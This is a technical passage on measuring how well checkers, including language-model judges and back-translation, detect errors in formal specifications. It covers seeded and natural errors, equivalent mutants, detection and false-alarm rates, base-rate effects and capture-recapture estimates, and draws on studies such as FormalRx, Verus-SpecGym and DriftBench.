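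These pairs can serve as realistic seeds for temporal logic:

| Requirement | Correct formula | Mistaken formula | What the mistake allows or forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever x holds, y holds from then on | `G(x => G(y))` | `G(x => y)` | Allows y to stop when x stops |
| x happens at some point | `F(x)` | `x` | Forbids x from starting later |
| x happens exactly once | `F(x) and G(x => X(G(not x)))` | `F(x and X(G(not x)))` | Allows x to happen several times before it stops |
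| x holds until y happens, and z happens then or later | `x U (y and F(z))` | `(x U y) and F(z)` | Allows z to happen only before y |

The most common problem was a missing or unnecessary "always", with 64 cases in 398 answers. In an Alloy4Fun exercise, a student asked to formalize "a protected file is at no time sent to the trash" wrote `no Protected & Trash` without `always`, so the formula restricted only the first state. This mistake is a good candidate for a seed because it appears in two independent collections.

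The frequencies depend on the task, however. The belief that `x U y` doesn't guarantee y appeared in 2 answers when the participants wrote formulas, but in 34 when they translated formulas into English. An experimenter who wants to imitate the errors of people writing specifications should use the frequencies from the formula-writing task.

Collected errors can also supply new rules. *What Bugs Do Prolog Students Write?* (2026) combines a taxonomy of students' mistakes in the logic-programming language Prolog with a data-based mutation framework. Hamidi and colleagues describe similar work on ordinary programs, in which researchers used real bug fixes and bug reports to learn how to plant faults. The experimenter keeps the control that rules provide, and each rule is tied to a mistake somebody has made.

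### Removing equivalent mutants

An edit doesn't always change a formula's meaning. A program could replace `=< 1` with `< 2` in the project formula, but the two conditions are equivalent because the number of projects is a whole number.

People produce equivalent versions too. In one pair from the code book, the expected formula is `x U y` and the participant wrote `F(y) and x U y`. Greenman and colleagues point out that the extra `F(y)` suggests a misconception but doesn't change the meaning, since `x U y` already guarantees that y eventually holds. In another pair, the expected formula is `(not x) U x` and the supposed mistake is `F(x)`. These are also equivalent, because if x ever holds, there is a first time it does, and x is false until then. If an experimenter copied both pairs into a seed set, the seeded formulas would be correct.

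A solver can catch this. In Alloy, the experimenter states both formulas and asks whether they always agree:

```
pred reference { all p : Person | some p.enrolled implies p in Student }
pred seeded { all p : Professor | some p.enrolled implies p in Student }
check { reference iff seeded } for 5
```

`iff` means that both formulas are true or both are false. The Analyzer searches situations with up to five people, five courses and so on, looking for a counterexample, where only one formula is true. Here it can find a person who takes a course and is neither a professor nor a student, which proves that the edit changed the meaning.

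If the search finds nothing, the formulas may be equivalent or differ only in larger situations. For example, changing "at most five projects" to "at most six" makes no difference until somebody has six projects. The experimenter can search larger situations or discard the seed. For LTL formulas like those in the table, a program can determine for certain whether they are equivalent.

Mathematical theorems are harder to compare. Mohammad and Sheikh count a formalization as faithful if it is provably equivalent to the formalizations that competent mathematicians would accept. But any two proven theorems are equivalent in this sense, since true statements imply each other. The maximum theorem and its trivial version with swapped quantifiers are both true, so a filter that discarded every seed provably equivalent to the reference would discard a serious error as harmless.

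One remedy is to compare the conclusions without the theorem's hypotheses. Let K be the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, and let f(x) = x. Then f has no maximum on K, so the correct conclusion fails, while the swapped conclusion still holds. The theorem excludes this K, which isn't closed, but the example proves that the two conclusions differ in meaning. The experimenter can compare hypotheses in the same way. For example, "compact" and "nonempty and compact" differ because the empty set is compact.

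Equivalent mutants left in the seed set make a good checker look worse. If q is the share of supposed errors that are really correct, d the true detection rate and f the true false-alarm rate, then

measured detection rate = (1 − q) × d + q × f

The FormalRx experts rejected 21.7% of the model's attempts. Some of these may have contained a different error from the one the model was aiming for, so q is probably below 21.7%. In the worst case, where all the rejected versions are correct, a checker with d = 90% and f = 5% would have a measured detection rate of about 72%. Wang and colleagues' filters can't rule this out, since neither compiling a statement nor asking the same model again proves that the statement's meaning changed.

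### Errors that are too easy, and several errors at once

A compiler can catch a seeded error that breaks compilation without knowing what the specification was meant to say, so counting that error would give a validation technique credit for something a simpler tool already does. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, 20% of the model-written versions and 42% of the rule-made ones failed to compile. Some of the model-written versions failed for reasons unrelated to the seeded error. For example, one original statement used a function name that newer versions of Lean no longer support.

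Formulas that nothing can satisfy are also too easy to catch. `G(Red) and F(not Red)` requires a red light to stay on forever and also to go off. A solver can detect the contradiction, again without using the requirement, and any scenario that the formula should allow exposes the error. A formula that allows everything is just as easy to detect. People do make such mistakes, so the experimenter should report them, but count them separately.

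A solver should be used to determine which formulas are unsatisfiable, because experts can misjudge them. Greenman and colleagues describe `G(Red) U (not Red)` as a common mistake and call it unsatisfiable. Under the standard definition of `U`, however, the formula holds if the light is off in the first state, because the right-hand side is then already true. It means "Red is off now". The formula is a useful seed because it would pass a satisfiability check but mean something quite different from what its author wanted.

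A version can also contain more than one error. For example, `all p : Professor | p in Student implies some p.enrolled` has both a changed type and a reversed implication. If a checker flags it, the experimenter can't tell which error caused the flag. Recording the detection under "changed type" could make that class look easier to detect than it is. Changes can also cancel out, as when reversing an implication and negating both sides preserves its meaning.

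People sometimes make several mistakes in one formula. Greenman and colleagues found this in some answers, and they warn that equivalent wrong answers can come from different misconceptions. It is hard to say how common multiple errors are in Alloy4Fun, because about half the wrong submissions are both too strict and too weak, but a single reversed implication can cause that. The practical solution is to use single changes to measure detection by class and to put combined errors in a separate class, as Mohammad and Sheikh did with 145 items in DriftBench.

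### Whether seeded errors behave like natural ones

Software engineers have long doubted that they can invent realistic errors, because people who plant errors overlook some kinds that occur naturally, and they favour faults that are simple to define. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, Aurigemma and Panko (2010) review these reasons and suggest that they may explain why seeding has worked for estimating how many easy errors remain in a program but has failed for difficult ones. They call for seeds based on a taxonomy of known errors that records how often each kind occurs and how visible it is.

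In an experiment by Nixon and O'Hara, four auditing tools scored between 27% and 84% on 17 seeded errors. Aurigemma and Panko later tested two tools on natural errors. Five students applied both tools to 44 spreadsheets that other students had written, which contained 97 errors. Out of 970 chances to flag an error, the tools gave a useful flag in 5. People who inspected the spreadsheets without these tools found 56% of the errors, similar to their usual performance on seeded ones. The tools probably did so poorly because 84% of the errors were in the author's plan, such as a wrong idea of how to calculate a figure, and such errors may leave nothing unusual in the cell.

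This wasn't a controlled comparison, because the tools, spreadsheets and scoring all differed from those in the earlier experiment. Natural errors also vary widely. Aurigemma and Panko cite a study of 50 business spreadsheets in which the tests in Spreadsheet Professional, one of the two tools that did badly on the students' work, accounted for 35% of the errors found. That study doesn't show how many errors went undetected. Still, a tool's results on one collection of natural errors evidently aren't enough to predict its results on another.

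A more recent experiment tested the same reviewers on both planted and real defects. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, planted defects in 47 plain-language software designs and had language models review them. Four main set-ups found between 79% and 88% of the planted defects that were visible in the document itself, such as contradictions and wrong facts. Farrag then gave the same set-ups 11 older designs, each with a real defect that somebody had later corrected, and they found between 3 and 5 of the 11.

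The gap is large, but its cause is uncertain. With only 11 natural defects, 4 detections are compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 69%. Those defects had also survived until somebody fixed them later, so the easiest ones may already have been removed. The comparison also depends on which seeded defects are counted. The single reviewer that saw only the document found 88% of the visible defects, but 50% when the count also included decisions missing from the design and conflicts with agreements recorded elsewhere. It found 4 of the 11 natural defects (36%), which is much closer to the second figure. Farrag had also removed some planted conflicts because trial reviewers detected them without seeing the agreement, so the mix of seeded defects partly reflects that selection.

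FormalRx allows an indirect comparison of planted and natural errors in formal specifications. Wang and colleagues ran the same checkers on their planted errors and on ConsistencyCheck, the set of Lean statements in which experts had labelled natural errors. The detection rates below are the ones they reported, and the false-alarm rates are derived from their published scores.

| Checker | Planted errors: detected | Planted set: false alarms | Natural errors: detected | Natural set: false alarms |
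|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 93% | 55% | 68% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85% | 23% | 49% | 2% |
| FormalRx-8B | 84% | 18% | 65% | 27% |

Natural errors may be much harder to find than planted ones, given the lower detection rates on the natural set. But GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also raised far fewer false alarms on that set, so they may have flagged less of everything. The evidence is stronger for FormalRx-8B, which Wang and colleagues trained on planted errors, because it found fewer of the natural errors while raising more false alarms. The two sets also contain different problems, so the source of the errors may not be the only reason the results differ.

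Mohammad and Sheikh offer some evidence in favour of rules. In a pilot study of 400 formalizations by a language model, four broad classes of error accounted for 94% of the faults that people found, and DriftBench's rules cover the same four classes. This makes it less likely that the rules miss whole kinds of error. It doesn't show that a planted error is as hard to find as a natural one of the same class, since the same kind of error, such as a dropped hypothesis, can be obvious in one theorem and very hard to notice in another.

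Alloy4Fun would allow a more direct test. An experimenter could apply the rules to the hidden formulas, count how many of the students' wrong meanings the rules reproduce, and then run one checker on the seeded and natural errors for the same requirements. Until such a test shows otherwise, researchers should not treat a detection rate on seeded errors as the rate on natural ones. Seeded errors still help show which kinds of error a technique misses, because the experimenter can make enough examples of each kind.

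### A checklist for the seed set

1. Define the error classes before running any technique, and publish the number of seeds in each. If the proportions are meant to be realistic, say which collection of natural errors they come from.
2. Store a situation with every seed in which the seed and the reference give different results. For a theorem, this can be a case that separates the two conclusions or the two sets of hypotheses.
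3. Make one change per seed, and put combined errors in a separate class.
4. Take out formulas that don't compile, that nothing can satisfy or that allow everything. Report how many there were.
5. Match each seed with a correct item from the same reference that carries a harmless edit of similar size, made by the same program, model or person.
6. Keep the techniques under test out of the seeding. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and relabelled the FormalRx errors and was also one of the checkers tested on them, which makes its score hard to interpret.
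7. Collect natural errors for the same requirements, preferably first attempts by the kind of people or models that will write the real specifications. Record how often each error occurred, and report the results separately from those for the seeds.

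## Scoring detections and false alarms

After a checker has run on a mix of correct and wrong formalizations, each item falls into one of four groups: wrong and flagged, wrong and passed, correct and flagged, or correct and passed. Researchers compute all their published scores from these four counts. The scores measure different things, and some of them change when the experimenter changes only the mix of items.

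### One judge and 527 specifications

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) published all four counts for a model judge. The errors were natural rather than seeded, but the scoring is the same. The researchers gave language models 581 problems from the programming competition website Codeforces and asked them to write specifications in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Each specification has one part that should accept exactly the valid inputs and another that should accept exactly the correct outputs.

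One problem asks for a range of whole numbers to be split into pairs with no common factor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI programming model, wrote a specification that prohibits only pairs of even numbers, so the specification accepts 3 and 6, which share the factor 3.

A test-based evaluator labelled each specification by running it on valid and invalid inputs and on correct and incorrect outputs, with an average of 234 test cases per problem. Many of these came from "hacks", inputs that competitors designed to break each other's programs. A specification that gave the wrong answer on even one test counted as wrong.

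GPT-5.3-Codex then judged its own specifications. For each one it received the problem, a few of the original test cases and the specification, and it answered "correct" or "incorrect". Of its 581 specifications, 54 did not compile, and Agarwal and colleagues left them out. Counting them as detections would have raised the judge's detection rate from 74% to 80%. These are the results for the other 527:

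| | Wrong according to the evaluator | Correct according to the evaluator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged it | 142 | 26 | 168 |
| Judge passed it | 49 | 310 | 359 |
| Total | 191 | 336 | 527 |

Three rates follow from the table:

- detection rate = 142 ÷ 191 = 74%
- false-alarm rate = 26 ÷ 336 = 8%
- share of passed specifications that are wrong = 49 ÷ 359 = 14%

The first two rates divide by a column total and the third by a row total. They are easy to confuse. Agarwal and colleagues report that the judge missed 26% of the wrong specifications (49 of 191), which a hurried reader could take to mean that 26% of the specifications it passed were wrong. The judge's user would care most about the third rate, because they see which specifications passed and want to know how far to trust them.

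With a different sample of problems, all three rates would have come out a little differently. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true rate, calculated by a method that captures it in about 95% of repeated experiments. For k successes in n trials, with p = k/n and z = 1.96, Wilson's formula for the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The intervals are 68% to 80% for the detection rate, 5% to 11% for the false-alarm rate and 10% to 18% for the share of passed specifications that are wrong. Smaller experiments give much wider intervals. A checker that finds 15 of 20 errors has a detection rate of 75%, almost the same as the judge's, but its interval is 53% to 89%.

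The interval accounts only for chance variation in which specifications were sampled, not for labeling errors or changes in the judge's answers when the same question is repeated.

### The evaluator can be wrong too

The evaluator is a stand-in for intent, like the references discussed earlier. Its rejections are fairly trustworthy because each comes with a concrete test that the specification fails. Its acceptances are weaker evidence because, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge, a finite set of tests can't rule out every error.

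Some of the judge's 26 false alarms may therefore be errors that the tests missed. If all 26 were, the judge's detection rate would be 168 out of 217, or 77%, and it would have no false alarms. The 310 specifications that both the judge and the tests accepted could also include errors, which would lower the judge's detection rate. If 31 of them were wrong and all 26 false alarms were real, the rate would fall to 64%.

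The measured false-alarm rate depends heavily on which tests the evaluator uses. If the evaluator had used only valid inputs and correct outputs, it would have accepted about 445 of GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications instead of 336. The extra 109 are too weak but not too strict. If the judge flagged these at its overall rate of 74%, the experimenter would record about 81 more false alarms, and the same judge's measured false-alarm rate would be 24% instead of 8%.

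Agarwal and colleagues also calculated how many of the faulty specifications a smaller test suite would have caught. The first few dozen tests of each kind accounted for most of the detections, and further tests mostly repeated failures that earlier ones had exposed. More tests from the same sources would probably find little more. But the calculation includes only specifications that failed the full suite, so it can't show how many errors would need a different sort of test to catch them.

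### When only one specification in twenty is wrong

In the judge experiment, 36% of the specifications were wrong. Suppose a team has more careful writers, and only 5% of its specifications are wrong. If the judge keeps the same detection and false-alarm rates, then out of 1,000 specifications:

- 50 are wrong, and the judge flags about 37 of them and passes 13.
- 950 are correct, and the judge flags about 74 of them and passes 876.

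The judge raises 111 alarms, and only about a third of them are real. Of the 889 specifications it passes, 13 are wrong (about 1.5%). Anyone investigating its alarms will now find a much smaller share of them real, but its approvals are much more reliable.

In general, let b be the base rate, meaning the share of specifications that are wrong before anyone checks them. With detection rate d and false-alarm rate f,

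share of alarms that are real = b × d ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

share of passed specifications that are wrong = b × (1 − d) ÷ (b × (1 − d) + (1 − b) × (1 − f))

| Base rate | Alarms that are real | Passed specifications that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 1.4% |
| 22% | 73% | 7% |
| 36%, as in the experiment | 85% | 14% |
| 50% | 91% | 22% |

The 22% row roughly matches Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most successful of the six models that Agarwal and colleagues tested as writers. It failed on 22% of the problems, though some of those failures may be specifications that didn't compile.

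The last row is typical of a fault-seeding experiment, because experimenters often plant one error for every correct item. In such a set, 91% of this judge's alarms would be real, but that figure mostly reflects the experimenter's decision to make half the items wrong. The mix of items doesn't affect the detection rate or the false-alarm rate, except by chance, because the detection rate is calculated only from wrong items and the false-alarm rate only from correct ones.

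To learn how many alarms would be real in practice, the experimenter has to estimate b separately, for example by having experts label a random sample of the project's specifications. The experimenter can then use the formulas to combine b with the two rates from the experiment. This assumes that the rates would be the same in the project, but they may not be. A writer who makes fewer mistakes may make subtler ones, so d could fall along with b.

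When the base rate b is low, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on the false-alarm rate f. With b = 5%, catching every error without changing f would raise the judge's share of real alarms from 34% to 40%. Halving f without changing the detection rate would raise it to 50%.

### Comparing checkers that differ in strictness

Any checker can detect more errors by flagging more of everything. Suppose a second judge has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 30%. It finds more errors than the first judge, whose rates are 74% and 8%, but perhaps only because it is stricter.

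One way to find out is to make the first judge stricter in the most mindless way possible. Whenever it passes a specification, roll dice and flag the specification anyway with probability r. Its rates become

new detection rate = d + r × (1 − d)

new false-alarm rate = f + r × (1 − f)

Adding random flags at r = 24% raises the first judge's false-alarm rate to 30% and its detection rate to about 81%. These results are slightly better than the second judge's, so the second judge's higher detection rate than the first judge alone is not evidence of skill.

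The same test is useful for published results. On the planted errors in *FormalRx*, GPT-5-mini detected 93% with 55% false alarms, and FormalRx-8B detected 84% with 18%. Adding random flags to FormalRx-8B until it also reached 55% false alarms would raise its detection rate to 91%, reducing GPT-5-mini's lead from nine points to about two.

A better way to give the checkers the same false-alarm rate is to adjust their cut-offs, which requires no randomization. A model judge can score how likely the formalization is to be right from 0 to 100, and the experimenter can flag everything below a cut-off. If a judge only answers yes or no, the experimenter can ask it five times and flag the item when the number of "incorrect" answers reaches a cut-off of two, three or four. The experimenter chooses each checker's cut-off so that it flags, say, 5% of a separate group of correct items, and then compares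 detection rates on the main set. Choosing the cut-off on the main set would fit it to chance features of that set.

Some checkers have no adjustable cut-off. A program that tests a fixed list of scenarios, for instance, has one detection rate and one false-alarm rate. To compare it with a checker that does have a cut-off, experimenters can adjust that cut-off until the two false-alarm rates match, then compare detection rates.

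### Precision, recall and a checker that always answers "valid"

Many papers report precision and recall instead. Both require calling one class "positive". Precision is the share of items the checker labels positive that are actually positive, and recall is the share of actual positives that it labels positive. Some papers call wrong formalizations positive because the checker is meant to find errors, while others call correct ones positive because a correct formalization is the desired result.

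The judge's results differ a lot between the two ways of scoring. The table below shows both, along with results for an imaginary checker that answers "valid" to everything. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

| Score | Judge | Always "valid" |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 74% | 0% |
| False-alarm rate | 8% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 86% | 64% |
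| Precision, wrong = positive | 85% | undefined |
| Recall, wrong = positive | 74% | 0% |
| F1, wrong = positive | 79% | 0% |
| Precision, correct = positive | 86% | 64% |
| Recall, correct = positive | 92% | 100% |
| F1, correct = positive | 89% | 78% |

A paper that treated correct specifications as positive could report a recall of 92% for this judge. Someone who took recall to mean the share of errors found would believe the judge misses 8% of errors, when it misses 26%. The same judge, on the same specifications, could also have an F1 of 89% in one paper and 79% in another.

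The checker that always answers "valid" catches no errors, yet with correct specifications as the positive class it has perfect recall and an F1 of 78%. It scores even higher when errors are rare. If 5% of the specifications are wrong, its accuracy is 95% and its F1 is 97%, compared with 91% and 95% for the real judge. A team that chose by either measure would replace its judge with a checker that always approves. Reporting the detection and false-alarm rates together makes the problem obvious, because the checker's detection rate is 0%.

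Readers can often recover the two rates from a published precision P and recall R, provided that the paper also gives the number of correct items C and wrong items W. If correct is the positive class,

false-alarm rate = 1 − R

detection rate = 1 − R × C × (1 − P) ÷ (P × W)

The judge passed R × C = 310 correct specifications and 310 × (1 − P) ÷ P = 49 wrong ones. If wrong specifications are the positive class, recall is the detection rate, and the false-alarm rate is R × W × (1 − P) ÷ (P × C). When a paper doesn't say which class is positive, the score of a baseline that always answers "valid", if there is one, usually shows which it is.

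### Many errors from few requirements

The Verus experiment had one specification per problem, but fault-seeding experiments usually include many wrong versions of each requirement, so the experimenter must decide how to combine the results for those versions.

Pooling divides the number of errors detected across all requirements by the total number of errors. Averaging per requirement calculates a detection rate for each requirement and then takes the mean. The two results can differ widely. In the university model, "Only professors can teach courses" has 33 distinct wrong versions and "A professor cannot teach colleagues" has 312. A checker that finds 30 of the 33 and 78 of the 312 would have a pooled detection rate of 108 out of 345, or 31%. Its rates for the two requirements would be 91% and 25%, which average 58%.

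The pooled rate depends most on the requirement with the most wrong versions, and that number may only reflect how many places a rule could be applied. Averaging the rates for each requirement is usually better for estimating how the checker would do on a new requirement, but it gives a requirement with two errors the same weight as one with 300, even though a rate based on two errors is very uncertain. Publishing the counts for each requirement lets readers calculate both. The same applies to the false-alarm rate if each reference has several harmless rewrites.

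Using many errors per requirement also makes the results look more certain than they are. If a judge misunderstands "colleagues", it will probably misjudge many of those 312 versions for the same reason. Agarwal et al. provide some evidence that results on the same requirement are correlated, though for writing specifications rather than checking them. GPT-5.3-Codex attempted all 581 problems three times and succeeded on 56% to 58% each time. If the problems were equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have solved about 18% of them all three times, but it solved 35%.

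A standard correction divides the number of errors by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of errors per requirement and ρ is the correlation between the results for two errors from the same requirement. With 200 errors, 20 from each of 10 requirements, and a modest correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 4.8, so the 200 errors carry about as much information as 42 independent ones. For a detection rate of 74%, the margin of error grows from 6 percentage points to 13.

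Having many people look at the same few errors causes a similar problem. Aurigemma and Panko describe an experiment by Warren Anderson in which 65 people inspected a spreadsheet with 15 seeded errors. They found 37% on average, but detection rates for individual errors ranged from 2% to 58%. Treating the results as 65 × 15 = 975 independent trials gives a margin of error of 3 points. If the aim is to estimate how well people find such errors in general, the sample is the 15 errors, and the margin is about 12 points.

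When the correlation is unknown, the experimenter can use a bootstrap. A program draws requirements at random from the original list, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the list contains. It then recalculates the detection rate using all the errors that belong to the drawn requirements. It repeats this procedure several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results is the interval. With only five or ten requirements, even this interval tends to be too narrow, and the only real solution is to use more requirements.

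### Estimating how many errors remain

Harlan Mills's error-seeding method, mentioned earlier, uses the detection rate on planted errors to estimate how many natural ones a program or specification contains. Suppose an experimenter adds S errors to a specification, and a reviewer finds s of them along with n natural errors. If the reviewer finds natural errors at the same rate as planted ones, and N is the total number of natural errors, then

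s ÷ S = n ÷ N, so N = n × S ÷ s

Suppose a reviewer finds 15 of 20 seeded errors and 6 natural errors. The estimated total number of natural errors is N = 6 × 20 ÷ 15 = 8, which leaves an estimated 2 still to be found.

If natural errors are half as easy to find, a reviewer who finds 75% of the seeded errors finds only 37.5% of the natural ones. The 6 natural errors found then imply 6 ÷ 0.375 = 16 in all, so 10 remain instead of 2. The reviewer's results would be the same in either case. The estimate of 2 assumes that both kinds are equally easy to find, and testing that assumption would require knowing N, the total number of natural errors.

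The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) uses fish to explain why seeded errors may not give a good estimate of the number of natural errors. Wardens tag 1,000 chub and release them into a lake. If anglers then catch 50 tagged and 300 untagged chub, there are about 6,000 untagged chub in the lake. But the wardens can't use the tagged chub to estimate the number of trout unless trout are as easy to catch. Seeded errors are like the chub, and natural errors are like the trout. The wardens could tag some trout and start again, but reviewers can't do the same with natural errors because they would remember where they found them.

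Planting errors at random doesn't ensure that they are as easy to find as the specification's own errors, although *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) describes random placement as the way to achieve this. Random placement can stop the experimenter from favouring one part of the specification, but it doesn't change the type of error planted, and a misread requirement may be harder to spot than a swapped `implies`.

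An older experiment on programs, *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, gives the assumption partial support. The experimenters planted single errors in 17 Pascal programs written by different people for the same task, which produced 408 faulty versions. Occasionally a planted error corrected a natural one. They measured an error's difficulty by how long the program ran on average before it failed. Both planted and natural errors ranged from easy to very hard, and the experimenters concluded that the two were about equally difficult overall. But errors of the same type varied widely in difficulty, so matching seeded errors to natural ones by type doesn't guarantee that they are equally easy to find. And time to failure measures how easily running a program reveals an error, which may have little to do with how easily a reader notices one in a formula.

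Even where the assumption holds, chance also makes the estimate uncertain. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*, showed how to calculate correct confidence limits for Mills's method. In the example, an exact calculation that treats the 21 errors found as a random draw from all the errors gives 95% limits of 6 and 16 natural errors, so the reviewer may have found all the natural errors or missed as many as ten.

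Mills's method is a form of capture-recapture, which biologists use to count animals. Another form needs no planted errors. Aurigemma and Panko point out that when several inspectors review the same material independently, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many errors they all missed. If one inspector finds n₁ errors, another finds n₂, and n₁₂ errors are on both lists, the simplest estimate of the total is n₁ × n₂ ÷ n₁₂. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that this estimate is biased for small samples.

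Only 3 of the 14 known faulty problems in *AuXSpec* were caught by both expert review and proof attempts. However the other 11 are split between the two methods, the formula estimates at most 24 faulty problems in total, so at most 10 that both methods missed. The formula assumes that finding an error by one method doesn't change the chance that the other will find it. The estimate is too high if the methods are good at different kinds of error, because the overlap is then small, and too low if both overlook the same difficult errors, such as a shared misreading of the requirement.

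## Testing back-translation and language-model judges

A program can run back-translation or a model judge on thousands of formulas without anyone reading them, so researchers have tested both techniques on large collections. Both depend on a language model detecting a difference in meaning. Back-translation should make this easier because the model compares two English texts instead of a text and a formula, but translating the formula into English can also hide the error.

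### How back-translation loses an error

Take the earlier version of "Courses must have teachers" with its quantifiers swapped, which requires one person to teach every course:

```
some p : Person | all c : Course | c in p.teaches
```

An accurate back-translation would be "There is one person who teaches every course", and the model that compares it with the requirement should detect the difference.

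But the translator may describe the likely requirement instead of what the formula means. Although it isn't given the requirement, the names `Course` and `teaches` suggest what it probably was. So it might write "Every course has someone who teaches it", because a university's rules would normally require that. This description matches the requirement, so even a perfect comparison would pass the wrong formula.

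The English description can also be too ambiguous to show the difference. "Someone teaches every course" is a fair description of the formula, but people also use it to mean that each course has a teacher, possibly a different one each time. The comparing model may use whichever reading fits the requirement.

The comparison can fail even when the translation is exact. For example, the formula might mean that one person teaches every course, while the requirement is only that every course has a teacher. The formula implies the requirement, so a model that checks only that direction will miss the mismatch. It must also check whether a university could meet the requirement but violate the formula, as it would if Ana taught only logic and Ben taught only algebra.

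If t is the share of errors that survive the translation and c is the share of those that the comparison detects, the detection rate is about t × c. If each step works 80% of the time, the two together catch only 64% of errors. To find out which step causes the misses, an experimenter can save the translations and have someone who knows the notation mark which ones still contain the error.

### Translating twice

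The round-trip method in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* formalizes the requirement, translates the formula into English, and then formalizes that English to get a second formula. This lets a solver compare the two formulas, instead of a language model comparing two texts.

The weakness is that nothing after the first step uses the requirement. Suppose the first step produces the formula with swapped quantifiers:

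| English description of the wrong formula | Second formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "There is one person who teaches every course" (accurate) | The same wrong formula | Passes |
| "Every course has a teacher" (inaccurate) | The correct formula | Flagged |

If the first formula contains an error, accurate later translations reproduce it and the formula passes. The check catches the error only when a later step also goes wrong. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett acknowledge this limit, giving the example of a condition missing from both formulas. They treat agreement between the formulas as necessary but not sufficient for correctness. Agreement isn't strictly necessary, because a correct formula with a bad English description also fails the check.

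The check can still be informative if the requirements a model gets wrong the first time are also the ones it translates inconsistently. The experimenters found some signs of this in 26 rules that no repair method could bring into agreement. Many had nested conditions, exceptions, or numerical limits that depended on another variable.

They tested the method on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code, using Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) and GPT-5.2 (2025). Between 45% and 66% of the rules passed at first, depending on the model and the legal code. When a rule failed, the same model decided which step had failed and redid it. After up to three rounds of this repair, between 78% and 86% of the rules passed.

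A higher pass rate doesn't mean the original formulas improved. Claude blamed the last step in 55% of its diagnoses for the traffic rules and 60% for the wildlife rules. Repairing that step rewrites the second formula and leaves the first unchanged. GPT-5.2 blamed the first step in 83% and 97% of its diagnoses, mostly because of the prompt. When the experimenters removed an instruction to examine the steps in order and repeated the diagnosis on the rules that had failed, GPT-5.2 blamed the first step in 9% and 16% of cases.

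The experimenters used BART-large (2020), a much smaller language model trained to judge whether one text implies another, to compare each rule with its English back-translation. They counted a rule as "drifted" if this model classified the two texts as contradictory or unrelated. Nobody labelled the formulas as right or wrong, so the experiment could not measure a true detection rate.

By a rough calculation from the reported percentages, the round-trip check flagged 23 of 80 drifted rules (29%) and 52 of the 373 others (14%) across both models and both legal codes after repair. Even this modest difference may overstate how well the check works, because the experimenters chose the two categories that best separated the rules that passed from those that failed. They left out the categories for back-translations that were stricter or weaker than the rule, where a dropped condition would normally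 belong.

### DriftBench

Mohammad and Sheikh tested back-translation and a model judge on DriftBench, a set of Lean statements labelled correct or wrong. According to the table of its contents, it has 932 correct statements and 1,200 wrong ones, all made by mechanical rules. Of the wrong statements, 284 have changed quantifiers, 348 have changed hypotheses, 156 have changed types and 145 have a combination of errors. The other 267 are in a class labelled C, apparently for the conclusion.

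The table below gives detection rates. The false-alarm rate is about 3% for every method except typechecking, where it is 2%. Typechecking flags statements that Lean rejects as badly formed, and the provability test flags those that Lean can't prove within a time limit.

| Method | All errors | Quantifiers | Hypotheses | Class C | Types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typechecking | 11.4% | 7% | 5% | 4% | 31% |
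| Provability | 41.2% | 46% | 62% | 33% | 18% |
| Back-translation | 58.9% | 66% | 61% | 59% | 40% |
| Model judge | 63.3% | 74% | 67% | 64% | 42% |
| Probes, general | 83.2% | 89% | 88% | 84% | 55% |
| Probes, targeted | 89.6% | 94% | 93% | 91% | 66% |

Back-translation found fewer errors than the judge in every class and cost about twice as much to run. Both were worst at catching type errors. An English description may not mention types, so "x minus y" can describe subtraction of either integers or natural numbers, although Lean subtracts differently in the two cases. Nearly a third of the type errors fail typechecking.

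The probe method is Mohammad and Sheikh's own. A probe is a statement that should, or should not, follow from the theorem. For the theorem that a continuous function on a nonempty compact set attains its maximum, one probe could be that x(1 − x) has a largest value on the interval from 0 to 1. The method has four steps:

1. A program makes a faulty copy of the English theorem for each of the four classes of error, and a language model writes probes that distinguish the original from the copies. The general version skips the faulty copies.
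2. A model formalizes the probes.
3. Lean spends up to 30 seconds on each probe, trying to prove that it follows from the formalization under test.
4. A score between 0 and 1 measures how well the results match the predictions. A score of at least 0.93 means accept, a score below 0.78 means reject, and anything between goes to a person.

### How far to trust the DriftBench result

The numbers come from a workshop paper with several inconsistencies. Its abstract gives 41.2% as the detection rate for typechecking, but its results table lists 11.4% for typechecking and 41.2% for provability. The paper states that DriftBench has 2,183 items, but the counts in its table add up to 2,132.

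The F1 score of 0.27 for typechecking is impossible if wrong statements are the positive class, because a detection rate of 11.4% would give at most 0.20, even with perfect precision. If correct statements are the positive class, the published rates and item counts give 0.63, not 0.27. It is unclear which figures are wrong, but these discrepancies are a reason not to rely on small differences, such as the four points between back-translation and the judge. Mohammad and Sheikh describe the judge only as a frontier model, so the 63.3% can't be tied to a particular model or date.

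The targeted probes have an advantage because they look for the same four classes of error that the experimenters planted. This probably isn't the main reason for the method's lead, since the general probes still found 83.2%. But the experimenters also used part of DriftBench to set the score's cut-offs, and neither the back-translation nor the judge was designed around DriftBench's error classes.

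A more basic problem is that true theorems imply each other, which also makes filters for equivalent mutants fail. The correct maximum theorem and its trivial version with swapped quantifiers both imply every true probe, and neither implies a false one. A perfect prover would therefore get identical results for them. The method can tell them apart only if, within 30 seconds, Lean can prove some probe using the correct theorem but not without it.

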